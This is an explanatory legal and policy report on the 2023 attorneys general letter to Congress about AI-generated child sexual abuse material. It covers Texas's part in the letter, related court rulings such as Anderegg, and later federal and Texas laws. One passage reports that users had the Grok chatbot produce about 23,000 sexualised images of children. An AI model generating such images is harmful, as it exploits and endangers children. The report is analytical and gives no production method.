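# Texas and the 2023 attorneys general letter on AI-generated child sexual abuse material

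## The letter of September 2023 and who signed it for Texas

Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, means sexually explicit images or video of children. Most American statutes call it "child pornography". AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with artificial intelligence, whether it shows a real child or one who does not exist.

On 5 September 2023 the attorneys general of all 50 US states, the District of Columbia and three territories wrote to the leaders of Congress about AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They asked Congress to set up an expert commission on how people use AI to exploit children, and then to extend the law to cover AI-generated CSAM. Angela Colmenero, whom the governor had appointed provisional attorney general in July, signed for Texas in place of Ken Paxton, the elected attorney general. The Texas House had impeached Paxton in May, which suspended him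 from office, and his trial in the state Senate was due to open on the day the letter went out.

After his return, Paxton investigated and sued companies over chatbots and minors. How far the letter can be read as an early sign of those cases depends on what the attorneys general wrote in it and how much Texas had to do with it.

The attorneys general of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and three territories (the Northern Mariana Islands, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands) signed the letter, according to the list that the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) published on the day. The attorneys general of American Samoa and Guam were the only two who did not sign. Accounts of the letter often give the total as 50 states and four territories, which counts the District of Columbia as a territory. Fortune (2023), carrying an Associated Press report, gave that count, as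 did the letter's chief organiser, South Carolina attorney general Alan Wilson, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Exploitation of Children* (Wilson, 2023), a note he sent with a signed copy to Congressman Russell Fry a week later. State AG Report's *Artificial Intelligence’s Potential for Exploitation of Children Alarms AGs* gives the correct count.

### What attorneys general do, and how they write together

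A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer. The duties vary by state, but according to NAAG's *What Attorneys General Do*, they usually include advising state agencies and the legislature, representing the state in court, bringing civil suits on its behalf, protecting consumers and proposing legislation. NAAG says the criminal work consists mainly of appeals, and it names only Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island as states whose attorney general can prosecute any breach of state criminal law. In other states, including Texas, local prosecutors try most cases. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted better tools for "prosecutors" and wanted Congress to change federal law, so most of them were asking for powers that other officials would use.

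NAAG is a nonpartisan association of the 56 state and territory attorneys general and their staff, and it is never a party to lawsuits. State offices draft its joint letters, while the association arranges discussion calls and collects signatures, according to *State Attorneys General NAAG About Consumer Protection* by Kelley Drye, a law firm that employs former assistant attorneys general.

The written procedure closest in time to the letter, posted by NAAG (2025), dates from February 2024, five months later. At least two Democratic and two Republican attorneys general must sponsor a letter. They supply the draft and a covering summary, and set a deadline at least ten business days away. Once the draft has circulated, nobody may change it, "even grammatically", without starting again and voiding the signatures already collected. If at least 36 jurisdictions sign, the letter goes out on NAAG's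 letterhead; otherwise, it goes back to the sponsors, who send it themselves. The current version, from NAAG (2026), keeps these rules but replaces the response form with a web page where each office clicks "confirm" or "reject". The rules in September 2023 were probably much the same, but no copy from that month was available to check.

A letter of this sort has no legal force. Congress can ignore it, and signing does not oblige a state to investigate, sue or legislate. An office that joins after the sponsors have finished drafting cannot change the wording, and may have only a couple of weeks to decide whether to sign. A signature is therefore decent evidence that an office did not object to the letter, but fairly weak evidence that it cared about the subject.

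### Three harms and three kinds of image

The signatories addressed the letter to Patty Murray, the president pro tempore of the Senate; Kevin McCarthy, then Speaker of the House; and the party leaders Chuck Schumer, Mitch McConnell, Steve Scalise and Hakeem Jeffries. They began by commending Congress for starting to study AI, but complained that most of the attention had gone to national security and education, and that the exploitation of children remained "underreported and understudied". They acknowledged that police and prosecutors were already pursuing internet crimes against children, but said, without explaining how, that they feared AI would make these crimes harder to prosecute.

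Wilson and the others then described the harms in order of increasing seriousness. The first was to physical safety: someone could use AI to search the internet for images of a child and work out where the child was, or even predict where the child would be. The second was voice cloning. Software can convincingly imitate a person from a short recording, such as a voicemail greeting, and fraudsters had already used it to fake kidnappings and demand money from parents. Wilson and the others gave each of these harms one paragraph and did not mention them again. The one specific change to the law that the letter proposes would not address either, though the commission it asks for could have studied both.

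The rest of the argument concerns AI-generated CSAM. The letter runs several kinds of image together in one long paragraph, and the clearest division of them comes from a signatory's press release. The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Urges Congress to Study and Respond to Harmful Effects* (2023) sorted them into "three main categories":

- images that falsely show a real child who has never suffered abuse;
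- images that show a real victim of past abuse in new abuse that did not happen;
- images of a child who does not exist.

The case for harm is fairly direct for the first two, since they involve an identifiable child. The attorneys general argued that making and circulating sexualised images of a real child, which they called "deepfakes", threatens the physical, psychological and emotional wellbeing of the child and the parents, whether or not anyone physically abused the child. They also stressed that AI had enabled people with no skill to falsify pictures, which previously took a competent photo editor.

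Images of children who do not exist require a different argument because they depict no real victim. The signatories gave four reasons why such images are still harmful. They often derive from images of real children who were abused. Even when they do not, they often resemble actual children, which can harm and endanger those children and their parents. Images that resemble nobody still support the market for exploitation by making abuse seem normal and encouraging people with a sexual interest in children. Finally, like deepfakes, the images are quick and easy to produce with tools that anyone can get.

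The first two reasons apply only when a real child is involved, either as the source of the image or as someone it happens to resemble. The fourth is about quantity, which makes any harm larger but is not a harm in itself. The case against a purely fictitious image therefore depends on the third reason, a claim about what viewers go on to do. Its footnote cites two British news stories. The BBC reported on a trade in AI-generated images, and the Evening Standard reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, had confirmed its first examples. Both stories concern whether the images existed and whether people were selling them. The signatories cited no research on viewers' later behaviour, which the third reason would need.

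The letter's 11 footnotes cite 13 separate items. Eleven are press articles, the oldest from April 2023, and the other two are a list of state AI bills kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures and the web page of a federal AI office. Even an FBI warning about deepfakes is cited through PetaPixel, a photography news site. The footnotes contain no statute, court decision or academic study, and the text gives no figure for how much AI-generated CSAM was in circulation. More surprisingly, the 54 chief legal officers mention no case from their own jurisdictions. None of this makes their worry wrong, since the phenomenon was new enough in 2023 that newspapers were a reasonable place to find it. The estimates have since become grim. An article published by NAAG reports that in 11 days around the turn of 2026 users had Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produce about 23,000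 sexualised images depicting children. But the letter reads as an alarm based on that summer's news rather than the outcome of an investigation.

### A commission first, a law second

The attorneys general made two requests, which they called "a good start". First, they asked Congress to establish an expert commission to study the "means and methods" of AI that people can use to exploit children, and to propose ways to deter and address such exploitation. The commission was to be permanent because the technology changes too quickly for a single report to stay useful. The attorneys general knew that several government bodies were already looking at AI in general, but they wanted one that dealt only with children, so that children would not be forgotten among the larger topics. They left the commission's size, membership, budget and place in government to Congress, and set no deadline.

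The second request was for legislation. "After considering" the commission's recommendations, Wilson and his colleagues wrote, Congress should act against the exploitation of children, "such as" by widening the present limits on CSAM to "explicitly" cover material made with AI. The word "explicitly" matters because federal law already covered part of this material in 2023. The phrase "such as" makes the letter's best-known demand an example of what Congress might do once its experts had reported. The attorneys general named no bill and proposed no statutory wording.

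Oregon, one of the four sponsors, described a process in which Congress would first appoint a commission to identify the ways AI can harm children and then pass laws to prevent those harms (Oregon Department of Justice, *AG Rosenblum to Congress*, 2023). Other accounts left out this sequence. The report that Fortune carried said the attorneys general wanted Congress to establish the commission "and" to expand the restrictions, and the Illinois Attorney General's Office introduced the second step with "in addition".

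The attorneys general asked Congress to set up a commission before changing the criminal law, which does not fit the urgency of their letter. They wrote that they were "engaged in a race against time" and that the walls of the city had already been breached. Yet a commission needs its own statute, then members and staff, then time to study. One reason to start with a commission is that legislators who write a criminal statute about a technology they do not understand may well write a bad one, and a standing body could keep the advice current. Still, a member of Congress who took the urgency at face value could fairly have asked why the simpler amendment had to wait. Attorneys general wrote again in June 2024.

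The letter's omissions matter more to the later Texas cases than its requests do. The signatories wrote to no company and asked nothing of AI companies, proposing no safety testing, age checks, duty to report or liability for developers. The nearest they came to criticising a product was to remark that many image tools are open-source, so anyone can download and run them "in an unrestricted and unpoliced way". They did not mention chatbots talking to children, and the only chatbot named in the document is ChatGPT, in the headline of a Reuters story in a footnote. Every harm they listed involves a person using AI against a child, whereas a complaint about a companion chatbot concerns what the product itself says to a child who is its customer.

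Attorneys general took up that second kind of harm later, in other letters. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to the heads of companies including Meta, Google, OpenAI and xAI about the safety of children who use chatbots (NAAG, 2025). Wilson was again one of the four leaders. The 2023 letter neither called for this step nor prevented it.

### Texas leaves the association

Texas signed a NAAG letter in 2023, though it had announced its withdrawal from NAAG the year before. On 4 May 2022, Paxton and two other Republican attorneys general, Eric Schmitt of Missouri and Austin Knudsen of Montana, wrote jointly that they were withdrawing their states. They addressed the letter to Tom Miller of Iowa, a Democrat and the association's president at the time. The Texas office also posted it on Twitter, according to State AG Report's *Texas, Missouri, Montana Announce Withdrawal from NAAG*.

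They gave two reasons for leaving, one political and one financial. In passages that D'Abrosca (2022) quoted at length, the three called the association's "leftward shift over the past half-decade" intolerable and said it had undermined NAAG's role as a nonpartisan forum. They wrote that they had raised their concerns with its leaders in a friendly meeting, but that nothing had come of it. The financial reason concerned the large funds from past court settlements that NAAG manages. Lucas (2022) reported in *Citing ‘Leftward Shift,’ 3 More Republicans Exit National Attorneys General Group* that the three found NAAG's answers about how it managed these funds inadequate.

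CEO Update's *GOP state attorneys general accuse national association of political bias* pointed out that the charge of bias came without examples. The financial complaint had more substance. Committees of attorneys general control the settlement accounts, most of those committees had Democratic majorities, and Republicans complained of stonewalling when they asked how the money was shared out. NAAG replied that any member could request that information at any time. It also told Lucas that it was disappointed and that the three offices would be welcome back.

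Wilson shared some of the discontent but stayed in the association. He told Lucas that he wanted to reform it and that it was working on too many important nonpartisan issues for South Carolina to leave. His first example was "Big Tech's impact on children". Sixteen months later he was gathering signatures for the letter to Congress.

States that had left NAAG could still sign the letter. Alabama left in 2021, and Kelley Drye noted in its 2022 article *Three State AGs to Leave the National Association of Attorneys General* that Alabama had continued to join NAAG letters and multistate settlements. The firm wondered whether the three states then leaving would do the same. All four states signed the September 2023 letter, and Knudsen, who had signed Montana's withdrawal, signed for Montana.

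That is a useful hint about whether Paxton would have signed had he been in office, though nobody can know for certain. His quarrel with NAAG was over its politics and its accounts. Every other Republican attorney general in the 50 states signed, including one of the two attorneys general who had left NAAG with him, so he probably would have signed too.

### Three attorneys general in one summer

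The Texas House voted 121 to 23 to impeach Paxton in May 2023. According to JURIST's *Texas attorney general acquitted during impeachment trial* (2023), he was accused of using his office to benefit Nate Paul, a property developer with whom he had personal connections, and of firing whistleblowers who threatened to expose it. The 20 articles of impeachment included charges of bribery and abuse of office. In Texas, an impeached official may not serve while awaiting trial. Under article 15, section 5 of the state constitution, the governor can appoint a provisional attorney general in the meantime.

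Governor Greg Abbott made two such appointments. The first was John Scott, a former Texas secretary of state, who served from 31 May to 14 July, according to the Texas Attorney General's Office. In his resignation letter of 10 July, Scott thanked Abbott for honouring his request that the duty "be limited in time" (Texas Attorney General's Office, 2023). The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Angela Colmenero As Interim Attorney General Of Texas* (2023) announced the same day that Colmenero would succeed him at 10 a.m. on Friday 14 July. The governor's office described the post as "interim", while the attorney general's office described the same post as "provisional".

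Colmenero was Abbott's deputy chief of staff and had spent the previous five years in his office, most of them as one of his lawyers. Before that she had worked for nearly a decade in the attorney general's office, where she headed the general litigation division. Her task now was to keep the agency running until the Senate reached a verdict. ClickOnDetroit's *Texas governor names second interim attorney general* (2023), an Associated Press report from the day of the announcement, already gave 5 September as the trial date.

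According to the footnotes of the letter to Congress, all but one of its online sources were last checked on 17 July, the Monday after Colmenero took over, and the remaining one on 18 July. The final text therefore dates from 18 July or later, so it must have reached the Texas office while she was in charge. It carries her name above the title "Provisional Texas Attorney General". It is unclear how closely she read it, because NAAG's procedure lets a designated member of staff answer for an attorney general.

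Texas does not appear to have helped draft the letter. Wilson sponsored it with Lynn Fitch of Mississippi, Josh Stein of North Carolina and Ellen Rosenblum of Oregon, so the sponsors were two Republicans and two Democrats. NAAG (2023) lists their four states as the leads and Texas among the 50 other signatories.

Many of the other signatories publicised the letter at home. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Urges Congress to Study the Exploitation of Children* (2023) came out the same day as the letter, even though Alabama had been the first state to quit NAAG. In the Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *Tennessee Attorney General Urges Congress to Study AI and Its Harmful Effects*, Jonathan Skrmetti gave his own reason for signing: officials had not been vigilant enough when social media arrived, and a generation of children was suffering as a result. No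 press release, interview or other comment on the letter by Colmenero or her office has come to light, although a new Texas criminal law on AI-generated images took effect that same week and would have given them an obvious occasion to comment. Their silence may mean very little, since the state's political press was busy with the opening of the trial, but it leaves no known Texas account of why the state signed or what it hoped would follow.

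The trial ended on 16 September, 11 days after the letter. The Senate acquitted Paxton on all 16 articles it voted on, and only two Republican senators voted to convict him on any of them, as CBS News reported in *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton acquitted in impeachment trial*. The verdicts immediately restored him to office, according to The Texas Tribune (2023). The Texas Attorney General's Office gives the same date for the end of Colmenero's nine-week term.

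## What Congress did with the two requests

Congress has not set up the commission or amended the CSAM statutes to mention AI. A congressman who cited the letter introduced a commission bill in April 2024, but it never came to a vote. The main federal law on AI-generated sexual images since then, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, protects only real people, so it does not cover images of children who do not exist. Congress also had less room to act than the letter implied, because federal law already covered two of the letter's three kinds of image and the First Amendment limits what any statute can do about the third.

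### What was already a crime in 2023

The federal CSAM offences rely on the definition of "child pornography" in section 2256(8) of title 18 of the US Code. Paragraph (A) covers images whose production involved a real child engaged in sexually explicit conduct. Paragraph (B) covers computer-generated images. Paragraph (C) covers images created or altered so that an identifiable child appears to be engaged in such conduct.

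Paragraph (C) already covered the two kinds of image in the letter that show a real child. Congress wrote it in 1996 with older editing software in mind, but it applies regardless of the tool used. NAAG's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, a journal article from August 2026, also treats generated images of an identifiable child as covered by the ordinary CSAM statutes. Those statutes might not cover a nude picture that does not meet the definition of sexually explicit conduct.

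Images of children who do not exist are harder to ban because the Supreme Court let governments ban CSAM mainly to protect the real children in it. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, traced this history in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that CSAM has no First Amendment protection, mainly because making it abuses a child, its circulation prolongs the harm, and its sale gives people a motive to make more. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court let states punish people for possessing CSAM even at home, again to protect the children in the pictures.

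In 1996 Congress went further and banned any sexually explicit image that "appears to be" of a minor, including computer-generated ones. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002). The reasoning of Ferber did not apply because the ban covered images that were not obscene and were made without using a child. The Court left in place paragraph (C), which covers altered pictures of real children, because nobody had challenged it and such pictures "implicate the interests of real children".

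Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which narrowed paragraph (B) to images "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor. A defendant charged over such an image can generally avoid conviction by proving that no actual minor was used to produce it. The act also created a separate offence, section 1466A, for obscene images of minors, whether or not the minor exists. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity. Under Miller v. California (1973), sexual material is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

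The statutes did not mention artificial intelligence in 2023, but they had long covered computer-generated images. The gaps were narrower than the letter suggested. An image of an invented child was legal if it was not obscene. Making or sharing an obscene image was a crime, but keeping it at home might not be, because the Supreme Court had protected the private possession of obscene material in Stanley v. Georgia (1969). Adding AI "explicitly" to the CSAM statutes, as the attorneys general proposed, could not remove either limit, since both come from the Constitution.

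Congress could fix other weaknesses by ordinary legislation. A conviction under section 1466A did not carry all the consequences of a CSAM conviction, such as sex offender registration. NAAG also points out that federal law has no exception for safety research, so a developer who tests whether a model will produce CSAM risks committing a crime. The letter did not mention this problem.

### The market argument and the Supreme Court

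The attorneys general based their case against purely fictitious images on the claim that such images support a market by "stoking the appetites" of people with a sexual interest in children. The federal government made nearly the same argument to the Supreme Court in 2002, saying that virtual images whet the appetites of paedophiles and encourage them to offend. The Court replied that a tendency to encourage crime is not a sufficient reason to ban speech, and that the government had shown only a "remote connection" between the images and any abuse.

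The government also argued that it had to ban virtual images to eliminate the market for real ones. The Court found this "somewhat implausible". It reasoned that if buyers treated the two as interchangeable, virtual images would drive out real ones, because few pornographers would risk prosecution for abusing children if computer images would do. This reasoning assumes that people produce CSAM mainly for money, and it dates from a time when the technology was primitive. It may well be wrong about people who trade images without payment. But it binds the lower courts, and the 54 attorneys general did not respond to it.

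The Court left room for a ban if the government could show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse. In *Anderegg*, the Seventh Circuit judges reviewed some of the research and found it inconclusive. They cited a 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission in which 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during their offence, but that figure cannot show which behaviour led to the other. In a 2012 report, the commission said that most research did not find that viewing CSAM causes people to commit sex offences in the absence of other risk factors. Both reports predate today's image generators.

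An expert commission could have worked on this question. That is probably the best argument for putting the commission first, though the attorneys general did not make it.

### United States v. Anderegg

In October 2023, a month after the letter, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated CSAM. The report went to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the national tip line for such material. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. According to a court filing reported by The Independent, they found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many of them CSAM.

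Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring them to a child under 16. When the Justice Department announced the case in May 2024, deputy attorney general Lisa Monaco said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM", as GZERO Media's *US Justice Department vows to bring more cases against AI-generated CSAM* reported. Her statement oversimplified the law. The government accepts that the images depict no actual child, so prosecutors relied on the obscenity offence.

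Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge in February 2025 and left the others in place. He held that Stanley protected Anderegg's possession of the images at home, and that the Supreme Court had already rejected the government's reasons for treating them differently. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld his ruling.

On appeal, the government argued that Stanley did not apply because the case involved interstate commerce, since the computer had crossed state lines and Anderegg had downloaded the software. The judges answered that the film reels in Stanley had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that Stanley protected only obscene material involving adults, but the judges found that the decision was based on the privacy of the home, not on what the films showed.

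It then argued that offenders could use the images to groom children, that the images normalised abuse, that banning them would shrink the market for real CSAM, and that prosecutors could no longer easily prove that a picture showed a real child. The 2023 letter lacked this last explanation of how AI would make prosecutions harder. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002, and the Seventh Circuit said it was bound by that decision despite its "misgivings".

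Judge John Lee, who wrote the opinion in *Anderegg*, also wrote a concurrence, joined by Judge Joshua Kolar, that asked the Supreme Court for guidance. He noted that Justice Clarence Thomas had written in 2002 that the government might have a compelling interest in a narrow ban if technology ever made it impossible to prove that real images were real. Lee also suggested, though the government had not argued it, that demand for generated images might increase demand for real ones to train on. Researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators. His argument resembles the letter's first reason, that generated images often derive from images of abused children. It looks more promising in court than the claim about viewers' appetites, because it ties the image to a real victim. But Lee said there was not enough evidence in the case to judge it.

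The *Anderegg* decision protects very little conduct. NAAG describes a January 2026 Florida case, *United States v. Yener*, in which the court followed Judge Peterson's reasoning but refused to dismiss a possession charge because the defendant had the images on a phone at a diner and in a storage unit. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene drawn images, holding that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity whether the children depicted are real or fictional. *Anderegg* also does not bind the federal courts in Texas, which are in a different circuit.

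The production, distribution and transfer charges against Anderegg survived the appeal. No rehearing request or Supreme Court petition had come to light by early December 2026. The usual 90-day deadline for a petition passed on 23 November, although a justice can extend it by up to 60 days. In November, Calvert (2026) argued in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that the ruling showed that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

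### The commission bill

Congress soon had the letter on file. The House lists the signed copy that Wilson sent to Congressman Fry, a fellow South Carolina Republican, among the supporting documents for a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 13 September 2023. Filing the letter required no vote and committed no one to act, but Fry later cosponsored the bill that took up the request.

Nick Langworthy, a New York Republican, introduced that bill, H.R. 8005, on 15 April 2024 with Fry and ten others. The *Child Exploitation and Artificial Intelligence Expert Commission Act of 2024* would have created a commission to investigate how people might use AI to commit child exploitation crimes, assess how well police and prosecutors could deal with those crimes, and recommend improvements. The commission was also to identify any statute, constitutional provision or court decision that impeded prosecutions.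 It could propose constitutional amendments, evidently because the drafters knew that a statute alone might not solve the problem.

The attorneys general had wanted a permanent body, but the bill's commission was to submit its final report within two years of filling its seats and close 60 days later. It would have covered only sexual exploitation, not the fake kidnapping calls mentioned in the letter. Its 13 members were to be experts in fields such as law enforcement, AI and child psychology. No serving federal, state or local official could join, so the attorneys general could not have sat on it. The Speaker of the House would have appointed seven members, and three other congressional leaders two each. Given party control of Congress in 2024, Republican leaders would have chosen nine.

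The bill gave congressional leaders 30 days after enactment to fill the seats. Even if it had become law on the day Langworthy introduced it, the final report might not have arrived until May 2026. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act before then, without waiting for experts.

There is good evidence that the letter helped bring about H.R. 8005. Langworthy's office cited it as "key background" in *Congressman Langworthy Introduces Legislation to Combat the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), alongside the small number of known prosecutions. Fitch, Stein and colleagues (2024) thanked him in a letter of 10 June, writing that they were "pleased to see our request was heard". He might have acted without the attorneys general, but no other federal measure has such a clear link to them.

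Forty-four attorneys general signed the June letter endorsing the bill, according to NAAG. Texas did not, although Paxton had been back in office for almost nine months. Alabama, Missouri and Montana did not sign either. Those three and Texas were the four states that had left NAAG by 2022, and all four had signed the 2023 letter. The other three had the same attorney general on both dates, so Paxton's return is not enough to explain the change in Texas. Relations with NAAG may have contributed. Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, West Virginia and Wisconsin, which had no part in those withdrawals, also did not sign.

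Paxton's office has given no known explanation for declining to sign, and declining does not necessarily mean opposing the bill. But it somewhat weakens the case that he would have signed the 2023 letter had he been in office. It also means Texas did nothing visible to support the one federal bill the letter clearly encouraged.

The House referred H.R. 8005 to its Judiciary Committee, and LegiScan's *Child Exploitation and Artificial Intelligence Expert Commission Act of 2024* (2024) shows no recorded vote on it. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. No reintroduced version was known as of December 2026.

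### The new laws and the bills still waiting

The first relevant law after the letter was the REPORT Act of May 2024, which widened online companies' duty to report suspected child exploitation to NCMEC. NAAG says the duty extends to AI companies. Senators had introduced the bill in February 2023, before the letter, so the letter did not prompt the bill.

NCMEC received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, the year of the letter, and 400,000 in 2025, according to the same article. These figures count reports, not images, and they include reports of people typing requests or uploading known CSAM to an AI service. Some of the rise will therefore reflect companies watching their users more closely.

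The TAKE IT DOWN Act followed in May 2025. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a real person without consent, or to threaten to do so, and it expressly covers AI-generated images. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The act helps children whose classmates make fake nude pictures of them, including pictures that might not meet the definition of CSAM. It does not cover images of children who do not exist, because it requires an identifiable real person.

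The TAKE IT DOWN Act addresses part of the letter's concern, but nothing shows that the letter led to it. NAAG's article discusses both the act and H.R. 8005 but credits the attorneys general with prompting only H.R. 8005, although NAAG had good reason to claim a connection to the act if there was one.

The ENFORCE Act would give section 1466A, the obscenity offence, the same sex offender registration, supervised release and presumption of detention before trial as the CSAM offences, and would remove the time limit for bringing charges. It would also update the definition of modified CSAM. John Cornyn of Texas led the bill in the Senate, which passed it unanimously on 16 December 2025, according to his office's announcement, *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Lee, Kennedy Bill to Prosecute AI-Generated CSAM Passes Senate Unanimously* (2025), which does not mention the 2023 letter. As of August 2026 the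 House had not acted on the bill, and no later vote has been found. The bill would not revisit the question of possession at home.

A House bill comes closer to what the attorneys general proposed. In February 2025, Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, introduced the *Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act of 2025*, which would remove the defence that no actual minor was used to make an image. Prosecutors could then use the CSAM statutes against a realistic image of an invented child without proving that it was obscene. That would conflict directly with the 2002 decision, and the bill includes a clause that would keep the rest in force if a court struck down part of it. The bill has had no vote and was still in committee in July 2026.

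Cornyn also introduced a bill on training data with Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. It would encourage developers to find, remove and report known CSAM in the datasets they use, according to *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Cornyn's office, 2025). This would address the problem Judge Lee later raised, but only by voluntary means. Congress Docket's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) records no action since the day the senators introduced the bill, when the Senate sent it to committee.

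### The child safety packages of 2026

By 2026 much of the activity in Congress had shifted to how companies treat children who use their products. On 29 June the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act by 267 votes to 117. The act combines more than a dozen bills, and its main AI provision would require safeguards for minors who use chatbots (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The 2023 letter did not mention children talking to chatbots. The package also covers privacy settings, parental controls and age checks on pornographic websites, but it omits the general duty of care that many senators want, which would legally oblige platforms to protect minors.

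In early August, a Senate panel advanced its own bipartisan bill to require online platforms to protect minors. Kimery (2026) reported in *US Senate panel advances online child safety bill* that the bill's future was uncertain because it differed from the House version. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act by voice vote on 18 June. The bill would give everyone a property right in their voice and likeness and require platforms to remove unauthorised deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). It could help an impersonated child, but it too applies only when a deepfake depicts a real person. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was negotiating with the White House to combine it with the Senate's child safety bill and age verification, in a package that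 would override some state laws on AI and child safety. If Congress does not pass these bills by 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

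## How Texas and other states changed their criminal laws

Texas House Bill 2700, which extended the state's child pornography offence to AI-altered images of recognisable children, took effect on 1 September 2023, four days before the attorneys general wrote to Congress. Two more Texas criminal laws, in force since September 2025, cover images of children who do not exist. There is no sign that the letter prompted any of the three laws. Local prosecutors bring the charges under all of them. The powers that the Texas attorney general gained in 2025 are civil and apply to companies.

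### The law that came before the letter

The Texas House passed HB 2700 by 145 votes to 1 on 2 May 2023, and the Senate passed it unanimously on 21 May. Before the bill, section 43.26 of the Penal Code made it a crime to possess or promote material showing a child "engaging in sexual conduct". Someone caught with a doctored picture could argue that the child had never engaged in that conduct. The enrolled text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2700*, ruled out that argument when the picture was made using an image of an actual person as a child and the child shown is recognisable as that person, by face or by another feature such as a birthmark.

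The rest of the offence did not change. Prosecutors still had to prove that the defendant possessed the image knowingly or intentionally and knew what it showed. Possession was normally a third-degree felony, which carries two to ten years in prison. Promotion, which in Texas law includes making an image or giving it away, was normally a second-degree felony, which carries up to 20 years.

Lieutenant governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the Texas Senate, soon asked its criminal justice committee to monitor HB 2700 and study how offenders use AI against children. At a hearing on 6 June 2024, Anna McAdams told senators that someone had made nude images of her daughter with an app designed to create such images, KERA News (2024) reported. In its *Interim Charges Report to the Texas Senate* (2024), the Texas Senate Committee on Criminal Justice complained mainly that the law still required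 police or prosecutors to find "an identifiable minor as a victim", so it did not cover realistic images that nobody could trace to a particular child.

The committee also wrote that the makers of easily abused tools should face scrutiny over their "potential liability" and recommended considering laws aimed directly at technology companies. The 2023 letter contained no requests to companies. Brent Dupre, director of law enforcement in Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton's office, testified at the hearing, but the committee did not record what he said.

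The legislature passed HB 2700 more than three months before the letter, so the bill cannot have been a response to it. The 2025 laws could have been, but the committee's discussion and recommendations do not mention the letter. Dunmoyer's *Bill Analysis* (2025), a supporter's paper for the conservative think tank Texas Public Policy Foundation, does not mention it either. Dunmoyer traced Senate Bill 20 to the committee's hearing and to a 2023 Texas law that made sexual deepfake videos a misdemeanour. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) gives the sponsors' reason as "the challenges posed by modern technology". Texas legislators seem to have been following up their own earlier work.

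### Two crimes for children who do not exist

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1621* rewrites section 43.26 and creates a separate offence for a "computer-generated child", meaning a depiction made with AI or other software that a reasonable person would find "virtually indistinguishable" from an actual child. Prosecutors must show that the defendant intentionally or knowingly possessed the image, or accessed it in order to view it. They must also show either that the defendant knew or should have known that the depiction appeared to be of someone under 18, or that the defendant believed the child was real.

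Possession is a state jail felony, punishable by 180 days to two years of confinement. It rises to a third-degree felony for 10 to 49 depictions and to a second-degree felony for 50 or more. Promotion is at least a third-degree felony. A defendant no more than two years older than the depicted child has a defence, which will matter mostly to teenagers.

The bill also made cases about real children easier to prove. Prosecutors no longer need to identify the child, and proof that the defendant "should have known" is now enough in these cases too. The law also presumes that a depiction shows an actual child unless the evidence suggests otherwise. Under the general rules of the Penal Code, a jury may accept such a presumption but need not, and the state must still prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The presumption addresses Justice Thomas's worry about proving that real images are real.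 However, someone who has an image of an invented child may face the heavier charge and need evidence that software made it.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 20* relies on obscenity law instead. It criminalizes knowingly possessing, viewing or promoting obscene material that appears to show a child, whether the image is a photograph, a cartoon or AI-generated, and even if it isn't realistic. The bill also bans using an image of an actual child "with the intent to train" an AI model to produce child pornography. That image could be an ordinary school photograph, because the crime depends on the purpose. A developer who accidentally collects abuse images while gathering pictures from the internet would not have the required intent.

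Both SB 20 offences are state jail felonies that rise to third- or second-degree felonies for people with earlier convictions. SB 20 and SB 1621 took effect on 1 September 2025. No House member voted against either bill. One senator voted against the final version of SB 1621, and none voted against SB 20.

To see how the law changed, suppose police find three newly made, realistic AI images on a man's computer at each date, one of each kind the letter described.

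| Image | August 2023 | September 2023 | After 1 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real child who never suffered abuse | Doubtful, because the child did not engage in the conduct | Third-degree felony if the child is recognisable | Same felony, and the state need not prove who the child is |
| Real victim of past abuse, shown in new abuse | Probably a felony if made by altering the original images, otherwise doubtful | Third-degree felony if the victim is recognisable | Same felony, and the state need not prove who the victim is |
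| Child who does not exist | No state crime to possess | No state crime to possess | State jail felony, even if the image is not obscene |

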